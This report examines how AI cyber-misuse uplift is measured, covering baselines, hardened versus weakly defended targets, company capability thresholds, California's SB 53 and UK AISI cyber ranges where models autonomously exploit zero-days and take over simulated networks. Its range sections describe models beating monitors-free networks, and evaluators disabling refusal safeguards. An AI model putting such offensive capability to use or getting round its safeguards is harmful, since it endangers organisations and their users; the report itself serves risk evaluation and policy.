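# Scoring AI misuse uplift against realistic targets: hardened benchmarks, weak defenders and what the data show

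## What misuse uplift is and why the choice of target matters

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI system could help someone who wants to do harm. Developers of the most capable models run these tests on subjects like biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, usually before a release, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from a body within the standards agency NIST, defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm, taking into account both the probability of the harm and its size. On this view, the risk depends on the attacker's motives and resources and the defences the attacker faces, as well as on the model.

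Uplift is how much an AI system improves an attacker's results over the baseline, which is what the attacker could do without it. A raw test score does not measure this improvement. If a model breaks into a test machine on every attempt, but a free program that has circulated for years does too, the model has a perfect score and an uplift of roughly zero. Attackers do have such programs, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that evaluators look for what a model adds beyond them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that anyone can download, and concludes that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. The paper also notes that most current evaluations still do not measure models systematically against these baselines.

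The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, or "uplift study". Researchers randomly split participants into two groups, give one an AI system, leave the other with existing resources such as a search engine, and compare their results. When a model works alone, there is no control group, so researchers have to compare it with an older model, a human expert, or existing tools.

Interest in the size of the effect is also growing outside the laboratories. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argued in a white paper that policymakers can now assume that attackers use AI, and that how often they use it matters less than how much capability it adds and with what effects.

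### Choosing a baseline

The same model can show large or small uplift depending on what the evaluator compares it with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines AI companies can use: human performance on the task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The paper uses "marginal risk" to mean the difference in risk relative to a baseline, which is the counterpart of uplift for harm.

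*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. With the second baseline, each new model can look like a small, safe step even as the steps add up to an unacceptable risk. The paper's review of company policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns that total risk can climb undetected when baselines shift.

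Even a well-chosen baseline is incomplete until the evaluator picks a target, because what an attacker could do without AI depends on whether the victim is a large bank or a small firm with an old server.

### Absolute and relative uplift

An evaluator can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for using differences when assessing risk. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be much worse than a 5% rise in shark deaths. Ratios are still common, however. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the expected probability at the baseline. That ratio reflects the quality of an attack but not the number of attacks.

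Both forms appear in a trial that Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran at the research institute RAND and reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. On the easiest of three attack chains (sequences of steps that make up an attack), AI access raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though that difference was not statistically significant. An 18-point increase means 18 more successes per hundred novices, but converting the 2.2 into hours saved requires knowing how long the unaided novices took.

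Measuring uplift as a ratio instead of a difference can reverse the ranking of targets. If unaided attackers almost never beat a target, a tiny rise in the success rate produces a very large ratio. The ratio has little room to grow for a target they often beat, because the success rate can't exceed 100%, but even a modest ratio there may mean many more break-ins.

"Absolute" has other uses in this literature. Williams and colleagues use "absolute risk" to mean total risk, as opposed to marginal risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute uses "absolute performance" when a test represents real misuse closely enough for its result to bear directly on real-world impact.

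### The vocabulary of targets and tests

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an attacker do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a fix, normally from the software's maker, that protects only those who install it. Patch lag is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system.

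A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix when someone first exploits it, so even administrators who patch known flaws quickly cannot close it in time. This is a large part of why AI companies treat the discovery of zero-days as a serious escalation.

A hardened target is a system with up-to-date patches, a configuration that follows good practice, and security controls. Sources differ on how strong these defences must be, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, reports limited consensus on what counts as a security "best practice". A weakly defended target lacks common protections such as prompt patching, strong login checks or monitoring. The target population is all the organisations an attacker might attack, whose defences vary.

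Evaluators mostly use two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", in a vulnerable computer system and submit it within the allowed effort. Many of these tasks come from competitions for human hackers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that competition tasks involve smaller and simpler software than real-world software, and that their designers meant them to be solvable and entertaining. It concludes that they are useful for comparing models with each other or with human experts, but not for estimating real-world success rates.

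A cyber range is a more elaborate target, a simulated computer network in which evaluators can test attacks safely, often over many linked steps. Ranges usually lack an active defender, meaning a person or automated system that watches a network and responds during an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that its ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and any penalty for setting off alerts. The complexity of such a network makes it harder to attack, but the lack of monitoring makes it easier, so "realistic" is an ambiguous description of a range.

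### Three questions that one score can blur

A headline such as "the model completed the range" can mean at least three things: how hard a target the model can beat, how many real targets it could beat, or how much harm it adds beyond what existing tools already allow. A model could rank high on one of these measures and low on another, so each needs its own evidence.

Finding the hardest target a model can beat requires a test with headroom, meaning that a better model can still score higher. Public tests have been running out of it. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security-testing company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise. He also said practitioners remain "very far away" from measuring whether a system can do something dangerous in a real environment. Harder tests would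 restore the headroom, but they would not necessarily show how many real targets a model could beat, because a model that beats a hard target may still fail on an easier one that requires different skills. For example, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, skill at finding memory-management flaws is weak evidence about whether a model can find design flaws in login systems, and vice versa.

Counting the targets a model could beat requires facts from outside the laboratory about what software organisations run, how late they patch it and whether anyone monitors their systems. It also requires a judgement about how reliable the model must be. In some settings a model can fail repeatedly without consequence, but against a closely monitored system it may need to succeed every time. A model that succeeds only occasionally could therefore be a real threat to an unmonitored network and nearly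 useless against a monitored one, even with the same average score in both cases.

Benchmarks come least close to measuring the harm a model adds. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. They argue that a capability test covers the hazard and only part of the frequency, because whether attackers adopt a capability also depends on cost, scale, ease of use and whether it helps them get past defences. Their example is phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to give up passwords or money. Studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. Another monitoring group recorded a sudden drop in 2023, which it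 attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not what held phishers back, though they allow that adoption might simply be slow. These figures are several years old and don't show the effect of current models, but the reasoning still applies, since a model can be very good at a step that was never the obstacle.

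### Why uplift differs from target to target

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the word "gate" for the point at which a given harmful outcome becomes feasible for a given actor. The actor arrives with a ladder partly built out of skills, money, tools and access, and AI adds rungs. The same added rungs may make a huge difference or none, depending on the height of the gate.

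An attacker may already be able to breach a weakly defended target with ordinary tools, in which case AI changes little about whether the attack succeeds. If the target is very well defended, the attacker fails with or without AI. Measured uplift is close to zero in both cases, and AI makes a difference for targets somewhere in between. Which targets those are depends on the attacker and the model, so the range shifts as models improve.

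The trial by Aguirre and colleagues shows the upper end of this. Nearly all participants failed to complete the more difficult attack chains, with or without AI access. On the easiest chain, novices gained 18 percentage points, as above, and participants with a technical background gained 5. Most of the estimates for completing whole chains were statistically insignificant, and the models dated from 2025, so the trial is better evidence of the pattern than of where the line falls today. A hard exercise also differs somewhat from a well-defended organisation. Still, an evaluator would have reported almost no uplift using only the difficult chains, but a good deal more for novices using only the easiest.

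A weak target that "already falls without AI" falls only if somebody attacks it. Often nobody does, because skilled attackers have limited time and better prospects elsewhere. Much of the disagreement about targets stems from this complication. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to consider targets that currently offer too little return for human experts to exploit at scale but that cheap automation could make worthwhile. For such targets, AI may greatly increase the number of attacks without changing the chance that each one succeeds.

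The guidance gives a simple example. If a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's operating time, the attacker can do the same work in 80% of the time and so, at perfect efficiency, attempt 25% more attacks. If harm rises in proportion, the added risk is a quarter of the baseline. The guidance then gives two reasons why it may not. Each additional target may be harder to compromise than the previous average, which would make the increase smaller, and cheaper attacks may draw in more attackers, which would make it larger. How hard the next target is depends on the target population, and a test on a single network cannot measure it.

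### Hardened targets or the whole population?

The dispute is whether misuse evaluations should cover a realistic range of targets, including the many organisations with weak defences, or concentrate on hardened ones, as the wording of several company thresholds suggests. The evidence concerns cyber misuse, and its findings do not automatically apply to biology, where an attacker still needs physical materials and laboratory work, as CSIS notes.

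Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, make the strongest short case for counting the whole population of targets. They argue that a shortage of skilled human labour, rather than of vulnerable victims, has limited the number of attacks. Many firms, which they call trailing-edge organisations, have spent little on security because they assumed attackers would not bother with them. That assumption fails once AI lowers the cost of each additional attack. If this is right, a model could fail against every hardened target in a test suite and still cause a great deal of damage, which an evaluation built only on hardened targets would miss.

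The case for hardened targets is that company safety frameworks exist to catch severe or extreme harm, and success against a network that existing tools can already break does little to show that a new model has brought such harm closer. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* studies programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, and identifies rare, hard-to-build exploits for widely used software as the main bottleneck. Drawing on historical cases, a risk model and a pilot survey of experts and forecasters, it concludes that if frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled actors to develop such exploits, data-damaging worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars in added damage a year. If most networks in a test were easy to break into, an average score could hide that capability. But such a worm would also hit weakly defended organisations, which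 run much of the same software and are slower to install fixes.

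## The targets written into company safety thresholds and law

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer, that triggers extra safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. Evaluators build their tests to match the wording of these thresholds. A company that has promised to act once a model can beat hardened targets therefore has a reason to test it on hardened targets and much less reason to test it on anything else.

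### What the cyber thresholds name

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI gives two examples: automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Only the first example specifies a level of defence. A vulnerability could be operationally relevant because thousands of small firms run the affected software.

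OpenAI introduces the two examples with the word "including", so there may be other ways to reach High. Read literally, the level could also cover a model that let one person attack hundreds of weakly defended firms at once. The risk OpenAI attaches to High is also largely about volume, as the company worries that automation could upset the balance between attack and defence by scaling up existing attacks.

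The Critical level is tied much more closely to strong defences than High is. A model qualifies as Critical if, given tools but no human help, it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them in many hardened critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. The table of these levels does not define "hardened" or "reasonably hardened".

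Meta (2025) described its first cyber outcome as the automated compromise of a corporate-scale environment protected by best practice, such as one with full patching and multi-factor authentication (a login check that asks for more than a password). Under the second version, the 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the environment needs only security practices "typical for that class of environment", and the AI has to make the attack significantly cheaper or faster. Meta also lowered the threshold for the model's contribution. In 2025 a model reached the top level if it would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario, but now a model that could "substantially contribute" to one already needs safeguards before deployment.

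Typical security at a small manufacturer may be poor, so Meta's new wording comes closer than the others to a realistic population of targets. It still falls short because the compromise must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which a break-in at one small firm would hardly do. Meta's examples of relevant capabilities also include running intrusions in "hardened enterprise scale environments" without being detected, so an evaluator who worked from that list could easily build the same hard test as before.

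Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now has no cyber threshold. The thresholds in version 3.4, in force since July, cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed an Anthropic cyber threshold that covered sophisticated destructive attacks but named no target. Cyber offence has moved to a separate compliance framework, in which Anthropic sorts model capabilities into tiers to meet California's law.

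The table below compares these thresholds with those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind. The entries for those three companies use the wording the Forum recorded in January 2026.

| Company and level | What the model must do | Target named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | "Reasonably hardened targets" in one example, none in the other |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits, or run novel attacks, without human guidance | Hardened critical systems; hardened targets |
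| Meta, 2025 | Automate a compromise from start to finish | Fully patched corporate environment |
| Meta, version 2 | Substantially contribute to a compromise that causes large-scale harm | Environment with security typical of its class |
| Microsoft, High | Help low-to-medium-skilled actors mount highly disruptive attacks | Critical infrastructure, as an example |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help low-skilled actors exploit major vulnerabilities, or experts carry out novel strategies | None for low-skilled actors; hardened targets for experts |
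| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled actor find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | None |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No cyber threshold | None |

A model reaches Microsoft's Critical level if it helps experts against hardened targets or helps beginners with major vulnerabilities in any target. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on expected harm, so its evaluators could in principle count damage to any kind of victim, provided the total is severe.

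After discussions among the companies that write these policies, the Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that they had converged on two concerns: models that help non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks alone. Several companies also treat success against well-protected systems as a key marker, describing those systems with terms like "patched", "hardened" and "state of the art". The Forum suggests that companies may need to agree on what "state of the art" security is, because there is little agreement on what good practice means. They also haven't agreed on what counts as "significant" uplift, so each developer relies on its own judgement.

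The Forum also lists abilities that would be strong signs that a model had crossed a threshold. The list includes attacking a hardened target autonomously, but not attacking large numbers of weakly defended targets. The Forum does raise a closely related open question about how to define cumulative uplift, where AI helps a whole population of novices and so shifts the balance towards attackers, as opposed to uplift that helps a single actor carry out one very large attack.

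### How OpenAI came to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, met its Critical threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

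Part of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

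The evidence closest to the wording of the threshold came from supervised trials on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts could monitor Astra for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. In the browser trial, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate trial on a hardened operating system, Astra found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control in less than 12 hours.

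These trials support the part of the threshold about zero-days. Their support for the word "many" is less clear, since OpenAI describes only the browser and the operating system in any detail. OpenAI based its rating on those trials, the benchmarks and outside testing. The UK's AI Security Institute later said that Astra's results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, also supported the rating.

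*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests by Irregular, an outside security company that worked with OpenAI. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

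OpenAI gave Astra a rating defined by hardened targets, but its outside tester saw no success against fully hardened ones. I don't think these findings contradict each other, because the two companies used different standards.

"Hardened" can evidently describe quite different sets of defences. For its browser challenge, Irregular switched off the browser's content sandbox, a major layer of protection, and notes that a complete attack would also have to escape the sandbox. In OpenAI's trial, Astra escaped it.

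Irregular's figures also suggest that targets are difficult to rank by hardness in advance. The company sorted its challenges by predicted difficulty, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra solved 63% of the Easy, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard. On a separate set of tasks about evading detection, Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%, so the large gains in finding and exploiting flaws did not carry over to staying hidden, which matters most against targets with active defenders.

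Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, added monitoring, and at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company expected the new checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work. The threshold may change, because OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

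### What the law counts as catastrophic

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. A California State Assembly analysis describes the law as a light-touch measure based on transparency, whose main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The statute, as quoted by METR, requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk", but the developer still chooses those thresholds and any target in them.

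The statute limits what has to be considered by defining catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, arising from a single incident. Losses from separate small breaches therefore can't be combined to reach the threshold. Unrelated break-ins at twenty thousand firms, costing $100,000 each, would total $2 billion and still fall outside the definition. If one self-spreading program hit the same firms, a court might well treat that as a single incident.

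The cyber part of the definition is narrower still, because it covers only a model that carries out an attack with no meaningful human oversight. It seems to exclude a criminal who directs the attack and uses the model as an assistant, which is the situation most uplift studies examine.

When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in 2025, the bill defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and did not limit this to a single incident. Lawmakers then agreed to amendments that brought the act much closer to SB 53 and probably added the single-incident limit. If so, neither state's definition counts the combined harm from small, unrelated breaches.

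The companies' own definitions of severity set a higher bar. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its financial threshold is at least a hundred times California's, though OpenAI does not require the damage to come from one incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) has likewise published a governance framework for legal requirements, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

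### Severe harm and small harms that add up

The argument for hardened thresholds starts from these definitions. If a policy exists to prevent hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, break-ins at small firms are far too small to be its focus. If each one caused $100,000 in damage, it would take a million of them to reach even $100 billion. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures cover lesser harms.

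A threshold also has to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. Existing tools already breach weakly defended targets, so a threshold triggered by any such breach would apply to almost every capable model. The resulting safeguards would burden legitimate users, as OpenAI expects Astra's to do, and the threshold would not identify which models had added to the risk. OpenAI includes this reasoning in its criteria for the risks it tracks, one of which is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that existing tools could not already cause it.

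Another argument is that small harms give warning of larger ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical online commentary, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. But it considers cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that a company runs on its own servers, since people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse begins, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is much weaker for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them. It also assumes that someone will connect scattered breaches to one model, but small victims may never learn how the attacker got in.

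The counterargument is that small harms can add up to a severe one, and parts of the frameworks already allow for that. Under OpenAI's "net new" criterion, an outcome can be new because of its scale or cost. A hundred thousand break-ins at badly patched firms in a month, at a few dollars each, would be new even though a single one would not. OpenAI also requires that the harm be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy, which is harder to satisfy. Breaches spread over several years, at firms that mostly recover, might not qualify however large the total harm.

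Meta has almost the same criteria and acknowledges that they leave out some catastrophic harms, such as those that unfold gradually, which it handles through other processes. Yet its third cyber outcome is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through scaled fraud, extortion and scams. The scenario involves automatically finding victims, writing to them, winning their trust and moving the money. No single victim has to be important or well defended, because the outcome depends on the total harm. If many small thefts by deception can add up to a catastrophic outcome, then presumably many small thefts by hacking can too.

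Meta's example is a limited precedent. The company puts no figure on "significant financial loss". Although the outcome includes extortion, the only scenario under it concerns scams, so it is unclear whether a wave of ransomware attacks (which lock up a victim's data until it pays) on small firms would count.

Counting harm spread across many break-ins would also require different evidence. A company would have to estimate how many people would attack, how many organisations they would reach and what each breach would cost, as some published risk models try to do. The Frontier Model Forum calls a limit based on such estimates a "risk threshold". It considers risk thresholds a more direct measure of danger, but hard to apply reliably because future risks are uncertain. It reports that most companies use capability thresholds for cyber instead. A test against a hardened browser leaves out most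 of the organisations that attackers could reach, but a company can run it before release and see whether the model succeeds.

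## The simulated networks used to test AI hacking

After breaking into one machine at a company, an intruder usually still has to find out what else is on the network, gain more access and reach whatever holds the money or data. Evaluators build simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test this whole process. The designers choose everything in a range, from the software on each machine to the point where the model starts, so a score means little to a reader who doesn't know the design.

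### How evaluators specify a range

Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the institute was moving from capture-the-flag tasks to its own ranges. A typical capture-the-flag task has a few small Linux servers that can all reach one another. The model rarely encounters false leads, Windows machines or monitoring. A real intrusion involves a lot of tedious exploring and backtracking, which competition designers leave out because it would bore human players. Ghanem thought this tedious work was among the bottlenecks most worth measuring.

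The designers of a range first decide which machines are on the network, what software they run and which of them can reach which others. They then choose the model's starting point, such as the open internet, a machine inside the network, or an employee's login. AISI's ranges in early 2025 assumed that the attacker had just got in, so completing one doesn't show that a model could have got in by itself.

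Some defences, such as strict login checks and up-to-date software, block attacks, while others detect them so that someone can respond. Ghanem said that a model's ability to avoid detection would probably be the first thing to check when evaluating these risks, and that capture-the-flag tasks rarely account for it. Monitoring software on a range makes little difference, though, if nobody acts on its alerts, because the model can trigger them without being stopped.

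The designers also decide whether to plant a route, which is a chain of weaknesses deliberately left open that leads to the goal. If they do, they know the range is solvable and can count how many links a model got through. Otherwise, they secure the network as well as they can and see whether the model finds something they missed. A range without a planted route is closer to what an attacker faces at a careful company, but a failure on it is harder to interpret because the network may have had no way in.

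The goal in a range can be to find a hidden flag or to cause an effect, such as copying data out of the network or changing the behaviour of a simulated industrial controller. Pass-or-fail scoring makes gradual progress hard to see, so evaluators also record how many checkpoints a model reached, or go through the log of its actions to see where it got stuck.

Finally, testers set a budget, usually in tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. AISI has allowed 2.5 million tokens on its short tasks and up to 100 million on its ranges. Models usually score better with more tokens, so a model that fails within one budget might succeed with a larger one.

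Good ranges are scarce. According to Ghanem, the people who know how to build a realistic company network are mostly busy defending real ones. Vendors designed many of the existing ranges to train people or to test older kinds of AI, and often restricted what a player could do in order to demonstrate a single flaw. AISI therefore ran its own servers and filled them with virtual machines, which are software imitations of whole computers. This gave the institute close control over the network and let it run Windows and unpatched commercial software fairly safely. However, some Windows protections do not work well on machines set up this way, a drawback that showed up later, in the hardest range.

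### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, nobody monitors what it does, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts.

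In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 and never finished. Pass-or-fail scoring would have given Opus 4.6 a zero, the same as a model that completed no steps.

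The average for Mythos Preview includes three perfect runs. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, not much further than Opus 4.6 usually got. So the newer model seems to have stalled at roughly the same point as the older one most of the time but occasionally got past whatever was stopping it, which is enough for an attacker who can try again.

Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly finish 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reported 3 of 10. Neither figure is enough to distinguish GPT-5.5 from the April version of Mythos Preview. In the May post, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10.

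Cooling Tower, the other early range, simulates an industrial control system, a computer network that runs physical equipment. No model finished it until the newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections and never properly reached the industrial part, so AISI did not conclude from its failure that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Failure on a range may therefore not reflect the skill the range is named for.

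AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could by itself attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had gained access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so these scores understate what an attacker with more money could achieve with it.

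### Zero Energy

Over the following months AISI made several tougher ranges, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route. According to the technical report, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model can find and use its own way through a network whose designers had planned for likely attacks and had the security design reviewed.

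The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the corporate, management and research sections each have a separate system for managing accounts, which makes it harder for an intruder who controls one to take over the next. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them. Each machine also has endpoint protection, software that tries to block malicious activity on it. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review it.

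The model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

The range took five months to build, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing twelfth to an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model that AISI ran for comparison, failed every run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

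| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
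| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models did their own security research, forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

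Twelve successes out of twelve is much firmer evidence than three out of ten, since a model with a true success rate below roughly 74% would very rarely succeed in all twelve runs. But all 23 successful runs took place on the same network, Zero Energy. They show that the two models can beat that network very reliably. More runs on it would not show how many other networks the models could beat.

### How far Zero Energy was from a defended company

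AISI published a long list of caveats. Several describe conditions that made the range easier than the hardened company it represents, while others describe conditions that made it harder. The most important is probably the lack of active defenders. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team watched the network, and no person or AI responded to intrusions. In April AISI had said that its future ranges would include real-time incident response, but Zero Energy does not have it yet. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days, which would have given a competent team plenty of time to notice something.

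AISI also had to turn off a set of Windows protections, including one that isolates login secrets from the rest of the machine, because they did not work well on nested virtual machines. The systems' patches dated from before September 2026, so the newest were at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Strictly speaking, that puts Zero Energy slightly outside the usual definition of a hardened target.

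Zero Energy's designers intended the model to break into the company's outward-facing machines before it could reach anything inside. An error in the router's configuration let the model skip that stage and reach protected internal services from its starting machine. Zero Energy may therefore have tested the first break-in little better than The Last Ones, which left it out on purpose.

The router misconfiguration weakens the claim that the models beat a hardened network, because a properly configured router would have made their job harder. But specialists spent five months on this network with help from a national agency and still left a gap they didn't know about. Ordinary companies presumably make such mistakes more often and find them later, so a network with an accidental gap may be a fairly good model of a company that believes its network is hardened.

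The range also left out some features of real company networks. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services for managing identities. AISI itself calls such a network unusual today. The range has no real users for an attacker to deceive and none of the old systems that build up in a company over the years. It is hard to say whether these omissions made the range easier or harder overall. Real users and old machines would probably have given the models more ways in, while a cloud provider might have closed some and opened others.

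AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse dangerous requests. This has no bearing on the network itself, but it affects who could repeat the result. A member of the public using the released product would not get the same help, though someone who stole the model or found a way round its safeguards might.

AISI thinks the results could also underestimate what the models can do. A bigger budget, better supporting software or a human expert steering the model could all improve them. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy provides no figure for uplift in the ordinary sense. The nearest thing to a baseline is GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison shows only how much OpenAI's models had improved.

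Zero Energy also had a narrow goal. It ends once the attacker has administrative control, before they have to do anything harmful with it, such as stealing the research or shutting down the business. A real attacker might get caught during that step.

### Ranges with an AI defender

Besides hardening the network, researchers can make a range more realistic by adding a defender. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthetic APTs*, using AI for both attack and defence. They mainly wanted to know whether investigators could still tell hacking groups apart if all of them used AI, so they had AI attackers imitate five well-known state-linked groups. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or a smaller specialised one that the team's company had developed.

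Each defender had a 30-minute head start to change passwords, tighten firewall rules and review the machines' settings. The attacker then had about five and a half hours, while the defender watched for alerts and could block connections, lock accounts or cut off machines. The team counted the network as compromised if the attacker gained control of accounts across the whole network or spread to three or more machines, and as defended if the attacker got no further than one machine.

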